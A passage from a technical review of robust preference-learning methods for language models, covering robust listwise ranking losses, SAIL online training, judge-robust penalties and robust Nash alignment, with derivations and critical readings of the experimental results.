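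Wu and colleagues also ran the models trained on clean labels through RewardBench to check for side effects. The robust version of the 0.6B model averaged 62.6%, compared with 61.2% for the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss, and both 8B versions averaged 62.0%. These results give some reassurance that a radius of 0.05 does no broad harm. They are otherwise weak evidence of quality, since the 8B model scored about the same as the 0.6B model, mainly because it did much worse on reasoning.

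All these tests rank existing responses. They don't show whether a policy trained with the robust loss writes better answers.

### Choosing the radius

On Qwen3-0.6B with 40% near-tie corruption, Kendall's τ peaked at 0.274 at a radius of 0.05, then fell to 0.247 at 0.2, 0.103 at 0.5 and 0.033 at 0.7. At a radius of 1, where the loss does not depend on the labels, τ was −0.053.

The formula predicts this collapse. When all four scores are equal, the recorded ranking pushes the last response down with a strength of $1.08\,(1-\rho)$, and the adversary can push it up with a strength of at most $0.75\,\rho$. The two balance at $\rho = 0.59$. At or above this value, the best policy gives all four responses the same score even if every label is correct, so it stays at the reference policy. For pairs, the threshold is $\rho = 0.5$.

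The useful range of $\rho$ is far below this limit and has no simple relation to the amount of corruption. A radius of 0.05 lets the adversary change a twentieth of each label, yet it worked better than 0.10 even when every ranking in the training data was wrong. In practice, $\rho$ is a regularisation strength that a trainer has to tune on rankings more reliable than the training data. Wu and colleagues probably tuned on their test prompts, because scores from their tuning runs reappear unchanged in the main comparison. That would slightly favour every method with a setting to tune, including theirs.

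They list adaptive radii and richer ambiguity sets as future work, and research on classification offers a model for each. *Label Distributionally Robust Losses for Multi-class Classification* (Zhu, Ying and Yang, 2021) gives each training example its own temperature, which the algorithm adjusts to how noisy the example's label seems. A ranking version could treat a list with clear quality gaps as more reliable than one full of near-ties. Goibert and Dohmatob also tried a gentler adversary that moves probability to the most plausible wrong class instead of the least plausible. For rankings, this would mean swapping two neighbours with similar scores, which is much closer to the mistakes judges usually make than reversing the entire list.

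## Robust training on lists the model generates itself

A fixed set of rankings becomes less relevant during training, because the policy's responses gradually become less like the ranked ones. Online training avoids this by collecting new rankings as the policy changes. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a judge ranks them, and the policy learns from the ranking before writing the next lists. The judge is usually a reward model, since people can't rank responses as fast as a training run produces them.

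When the policy generates its own lists, the training data change as the policy changes, so the judge's mistakes can compound. If a reward model overrates long answers, the policy learns to write longer ones, and the next round of rankings is between long answers and even longer ones.

The reward model also has to make finer distinctions when lists are longer. If the quality of a policy's responses to a prompt is normally distributed, two responses differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average. The average gap between neighbours in the ranking is 0.69 standard deviations in a list of four and 0.41 in a list of eight.

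### SAIL

Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, treat online training as two nested problems. The outer problem fits a reward to comparisons of responses, and the inner one finds the best policy for that reward. The two are entangled because the inner policy writes the responses that the outer problem compares. Solving them directly requires second derivatives, which are too expensive for a language model. But the DPO derivation already gives the inner solution in closed form, so the two problems collapse into one loss:

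$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAIL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\sigma\big(g(x,y_w)-g(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is the DPO loss, except that the policy itself writes both responses. With $\ell$ for the loss of one pair, the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAIL}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\ell\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\big].$$

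The first part is the usual DPO gradient. The second part makes the policy less likely to generate pairs with an above-average loss. This favours varied pairs, because two identical responses always have a loss of 0.69, while a correctly ordered pair with a clear score gap has a lower loss. Ding and colleagues welcome this effect as a form of exploration.

The second term also changes which policy minimises the loss. Suppose the reference policy writes responses A and B equally often, 80% of judgements favour A, and $\beta=1$. DPO learns a score gap of 1.39, and its policy writes A 80% of the time. The SAIL loss is lowest at a gap of 0.95, where the policy writes A only 72% of the time. A policy that always wrote A would never produce a pair it could order correctly. At $\beta=0.1$, the SAIL loss is lowest at a gap of 0.15. Ding and colleagues list convergence to the ground truth among their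 contributions, but in this example the minimum of the SAIL loss differs from the ground truth even with perfect labels.

The experiments kept most of the ordinary DPO data and mixed in a share of new comparisons, with the extra gradient scaled to 0.2 or 0.3 of its full size. The new comparisons came from three sources. In DDP, the policy relabels the dataset's responses using its own implicit scores. In DPP, the policy generates the responses and labels them itself. In DPR, the policy generates the responses and a reward model labels them. The table gives results for Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3 (8 billion) trained on UltraFeedback. The win rates come from GPT-4 comparing each model's answers with the dataset's chosen responses, and MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10. The extra training time is from an earlier test on a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

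| Training | Extra time | Phi-3, win rate | Phi-3, MT-Bench | Llama-3, win rate | Llama-3, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.3 | 8.26 | 34.0 | 8.10 |
| DPO | – | 34.2 | 8.44 | 39.1 | 8.05 |
| SAIL, DDP | 12% | 40.9 | 8.15 | 36.4 | 8.08 |
| SAIL, DPP | 86% | 46.7 | 8.55 | 50.4 | 8.33 |
| SAIL, DPR | 189% | 42.3 | 8.37 | 47.2 | 8.61 |

The versions that train on the policy's own responses beat DPO by 8 to 12 points in win rate. By contrast, DDP had a lower win rate than DPO on Llama-3, even though it widened the gap between the implicit scores of chosen and rejected responses from 3.32 to 4.30. Separating existing responses more sharply therefore did not make the model write better ones.

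The only trained baseline is DPO on fixed data. Ding and colleagues left out iterative DPO because of the compute it requires. Iterative DPO also trains on fresh responses but omits the second gradient term. Without that comparison, the gains may come entirely from the fresh responses.

### The online robust listwise algorithm

Wu and colleagues extend SAIL from pairs to lists and add their robust ranking loss. Each training step goes as follows:

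1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample $K$ responses to each from the current policy.
2. Rank each list with a fixed reward model.
3. Compute the robust loss $\ell_{\text{rob}}$ from the recorded ranking and the worst-case ranking, which a single sort of the scores provides.
4. Compute the gradient, including a term for the policy's role in producing the list:
$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{rob}} + \ell_{\text{rob}}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$
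5. Update the policy and discard the lists.

With $K=2$ and $\rho=0$ this is SAIL with reward-model labels.

The last term in the gradient is noisy. At the start of training, every list of four has a loss of 3.18 whatever its ranking, so the term lowers the probability of every response the policy has just written, good or bad. These effects cancel over many samples, but not in a single batch. Reinforcement learning usually reduces this noise by subtracting a baseline from the loss, which leaves the average gradient unchanged, but the formula of Wu and colleagues has no baseline.

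### Why convexity is lost

The robust loss is convex when the lists are fixed and the policy is log-linear. When the policy generates the lists, the objective multiplies each list's loss by the probability of generating that list, and the product is generally not convex. Training can then lower the loss either by improving how the policy orders its responses or by stopping it from generating the lists it orders badly.

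The example with responses A and B shows the problem even without a robust correction. Suppose that at $\beta=1$ the policy writes B 95% of the time, although 80% of judgements favour A. Its loss is 0.86. To reach the best policy, it would have to write A more often, which at first produces more of the A–B pairs it gets wrong and raises the loss to 0.91. A gradient step therefore moves the policy further towards B. As A disappears from its output, the loss falls towards 0.69 and the loss surface flattens.

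Wu and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this setting, called stationarity. The policy at a randomly chosen training step is, on average, close to a point where the robust loss is nearly flat. At the edge of the allowed parameters, "flat" means that no permitted change lowers the loss much. The number of training steps needed grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds the squared slope of a smoothed version of the loss.

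The loss can be nearly flat at a bad policy, such as the one that almost always writes B. It may also be steep at the chosen policy, because the robust loss has kinks where two responses swap places in the worst-case ranking. Li and colleagues, who prove the same kind of result for pairs, point out that finding the nearly flat point nearby requires solving another optimisation problem.

The bound on the number of steps also grows roughly like $K^6$ with list length $K$, because each list's loss sums over $K$ stages and the extra term sums $K$ gradients. If the feature vectors and the distance from the reference policy are at most 1, going from pairs to lists of four multiplies the bound by about 105. For lists of four and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is about 28 billion steps, even if the smoothed loss starts only 1 above its minimum. Actual training takes far fewer steps, so the bound doesn't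 help in deciding how long to train.

A stronger guarantee is possible for pairs. In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that the SAIL loss is convex as long as $\beta$ times the distance from the starting parameters stays below about 0.174. With features of length at most 1, no score gap in this small region can exceed 0.35, so the policy can't represent any preference stronger than 59 to 41. They then show that adding a strong enough penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ makes the loss convex over the whole allowed region, and training reaches the global minimum of the penalised loss. This minimum lies closer to the reference policy than the minimum of the original loss.

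### The Qwen3 experiments

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback prompts. They ranked the responses with the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, which Ding and colleagues also used in their larger experiments. The table shows how often this reward model preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting model's, and how often GPT-4 preferred it to the dataset's chosen response. The next column appears to count a tie as half a win. Kendall's τ measures how well the policy's scores reproduce the reward model's ranking.

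| Model, list length and radius | Reward model, win rate | GPT-4, win rate | GPT-4, with ties | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, before training | 50.0 | 5.9 | 14.5 | 0.155 |
| 0.6B, $K=2$, $\rho=0$ | 61.7 | 7.8 | 15.8 | 0.121 |
| 0.6B, $K=2$, $\rho=0.02$ | 62.9 | 10.2 | 17.8 | 0.172 |
| 0.6B, $K=2$, $\rho=0.05$ | 56.2 | 7.1 | 16.9 | 0.085 |
| 0.6B, $K=4$, $\rho=0$ | 61.7 | 5.9 | 14.8 | 0.152 |
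| 0.6B, $K=4$, $\rho=0.02$ | 64.1 | 10.5 | 18.8 | 0.163 |
| 0.6B, $K=4$, $\rho=0.05$ | 61.7 | 9.4 | 18.6 | 0.125 |
| 8B, before training | 50.0 | 24.6 | 42.6 | 0.026 |
| 8B, $K=2$, $\rho=0$ | 67.2 | 25.0 | 43.8 | 0.223 |
| 8B, $K=2$, $\rho=0.02$ | 66.0 | 25.0 | 47.5 | 0.238 |
| 8B, $K=2$, $\rho=0.05$ | 69.5 | 27.7 | 48.8 | 0.225 |
| 8B, $K=4$, $\rho=0$ | 65.6 | 23.8 | 45.9 | 0.218 |
| 8B, $K=4$, $\rho=0.02$ | 65.2 | 24.2 | 46.1 | 0.226 |
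| 8B, $K=4$, $\rho=0.05$ | 71.9 | 28.9 | 48.0 | 0.243 |
| 8B, $K=4$, $\rho=0.10$ | 68.4 | 25.8 | 46.5 | 0.265 |

Without robustness, lists of four gave no consistent gain over pairs. The GPT-4 win rate was one to two points lower for both models, while some other measures rose slightly. With a suitable radius, lists of four had the highest GPT-4 win rate for each model, 10.5% and 28.9%. Wu and colleagues conclude that longer lists contain more ranking errors from the reward model, and that the robust loss makes the extra information usable.

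The differences are too small to establish this. The paper doesn't state the size of the evaluation set, but the percentages fit 256 prompts. If so, the best result for lists of four beats the best result for pairs by three prompts on the 8B model and by one on the 0.6B model. A win rate near 28% has a standard error of almost three percentage points on a set of this size. When ties count, the best 8B result comes from pairs.

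Robust training also helped with pairs ($K=2$), where the best radius raised the GPT-4 win rate by 2.4 and 2.7 points for the two models. At $K=4$, the gains were 4.6 and 5.1 points. The evidence that longer lists benefit more is a difference of about six prompts per model.

The radius with the highest GPT-4 win rate was 0.02 for the small model and 0.05 for the large one. A radius of 0.02 made almost no difference to the large model at $K=4$, and 0.05 put the small model slightly below the non-robust baseline at $K=2$. Choosing the best radius on the evaluation prompts also biases the comparison towards the robust method.

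The measured improvement was much larger under the reward model than under GPT-4. The best 8B policy beat the starting model on 72% of prompts under the reward model, but its win rate under GPT-4 rose only from 24.6% to 28.9%. These figures aren't directly comparable because the policy faced a different opponent in each evaluation. Still, the policy probably learned some of the reward model's biases, as in the LiPO experiments.

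### An unreliable pairwise judge

Li and colleagues apply their penalty, $\rho$ times the absolute score gap, to the pairs that SAIL's policy generates. It guards against a judge whose preference probabilities are wrong by up to $\rho$. In online training, the penalty is small if the policy stays near the reference policy, where all gaps are small, or if it generates the same response nearly every time, so that the two responses in a pair rarely differ. If there are only two possible responses and the reference policy generates them equally often, the penalty peaks when the log-ratio gap is about 1.5 and then shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. Beyond the peak, it encourages the policy to collapse onto one response instead of staying near the reference policy.

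The experiment used a small artificial problem with 12 fixed responses per prompt and a log-linear policy with seven features. The training judge was biased towards a style feature whenever style conflicted with true quality. The table gives average results over ten runs in which the bias changed preference probabilities by up to 0.075.

| Method | Loss under the true judge | Loss under the worst judge | Mean absolute log-ratio gap |
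|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 0.6923 | 0.6960 | 0.4928 |
| Robust SAIL | 0.6931 | 0.6932 | 0.0025 |

Robust SAIL had a lower worst-case loss than SAIL in all ten runs, and also at the other two bias levels. But an untrained policy has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.6931, under every judge, so it would do about as well as Robust SAIL on the worst-case test. SAIL learned little too, since its average score gap at $\beta=0.1$ was only 0.05, which corresponds to predicting a 51–49 preference. The experiment confirms that the penalty reduces sensitivity to the judge, but it doesn't show that a policy can be robust and still learn something useful.

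### Robust Nash alignment

All these methods assume that a single reward explains the judge's choices. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and works directly with the probability that one response beats another. It builds on Nash learning from human feedback, which, ignoring a KL penalty, looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy exists even when preferences form a cycle.

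However, the unbeaten policy can change sharply when preferences change only slightly. Suppose A beats B 53% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats A 80% of the time. Without the KL penalty, the unbeaten policy writes A and B 48% of the time each and C 5% of the time. If B instead beats A 53% of the time, B beats both of the others and the unbeaten policy always writes B. Most datasets would not be enough to distinguish these two cases reliably.

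Ahmed and colleagues maximise the model's win rate against the strongest opponent, under the least favourable preference probabilities within a KL radius $\rho$ of the estimated ones. The radius limits the total change across all pairs, so the adversary concentrates its changes on the pairs where a small change lowers the win rate most.

Solving this problem exactly is intractable in general, because the worst opponent and the worst probabilities depend on each other. The algorithm instead jointly updates the policy, its opponent, the preference probabilities, and the weight of a penalty for moving those probabilities away from the estimates. Each update extrapolates from the last two gradients, which dampens the cycling common in such games.

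For a finite set of responses, the average policy's robust value falls short of the best possible by at most a fixed error plus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps. Under the basic assumptions, the fixed error is at least $\rho/(4\beta)$, where $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. At $\rho=0.2$ and $\beta=0.05$, which Ahmed and colleagues use in one experiment, the fixed error is at least 1. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the guarantee is of little use there unless a further assumption removes the fixed error. They state that their experiments do not verify the guarantees.

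In 60 artificial three-response games with a fragile cycle, robust training raised the worst-case value in every game when the test radius matched the training radius. At a radius of 0.2, the average gain was 0.031, which is 96% of the possible improvement. At a test radius of 0.05, the same policy did worse on average than the ordinary Nash policy.

They also trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. PairRM, a model that compares two responses directly, supplied the training preferences. Three other language models compared the robust policy's summaries with those of the ordinary Nash method on 1,000 posts.

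| Training radius | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma-4 | Nemotron-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8 | 57.7 | 49.2 |
| 0.05 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 73.2 |

The robust policy clearly won five of the six comparisons. None of the three judges was used in training, so the comparisons test the policy under a change of judge. Dropping the assumption of a single reward probably contributed little, because PairRM's preferences nearly fit that assumption. The closest Bradley–Terry model differed from them by an average of 3.1 percentage points, and only 1.4% of triples formed a cycle.

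The robust method also trains a separate opponent, whereas the ordinary Nash method draws its opponent's text from a blend of the policy and the reference policy. Training the separate opponent with the radius set to zero would show how much of the gain comes from the uncertain preferences.
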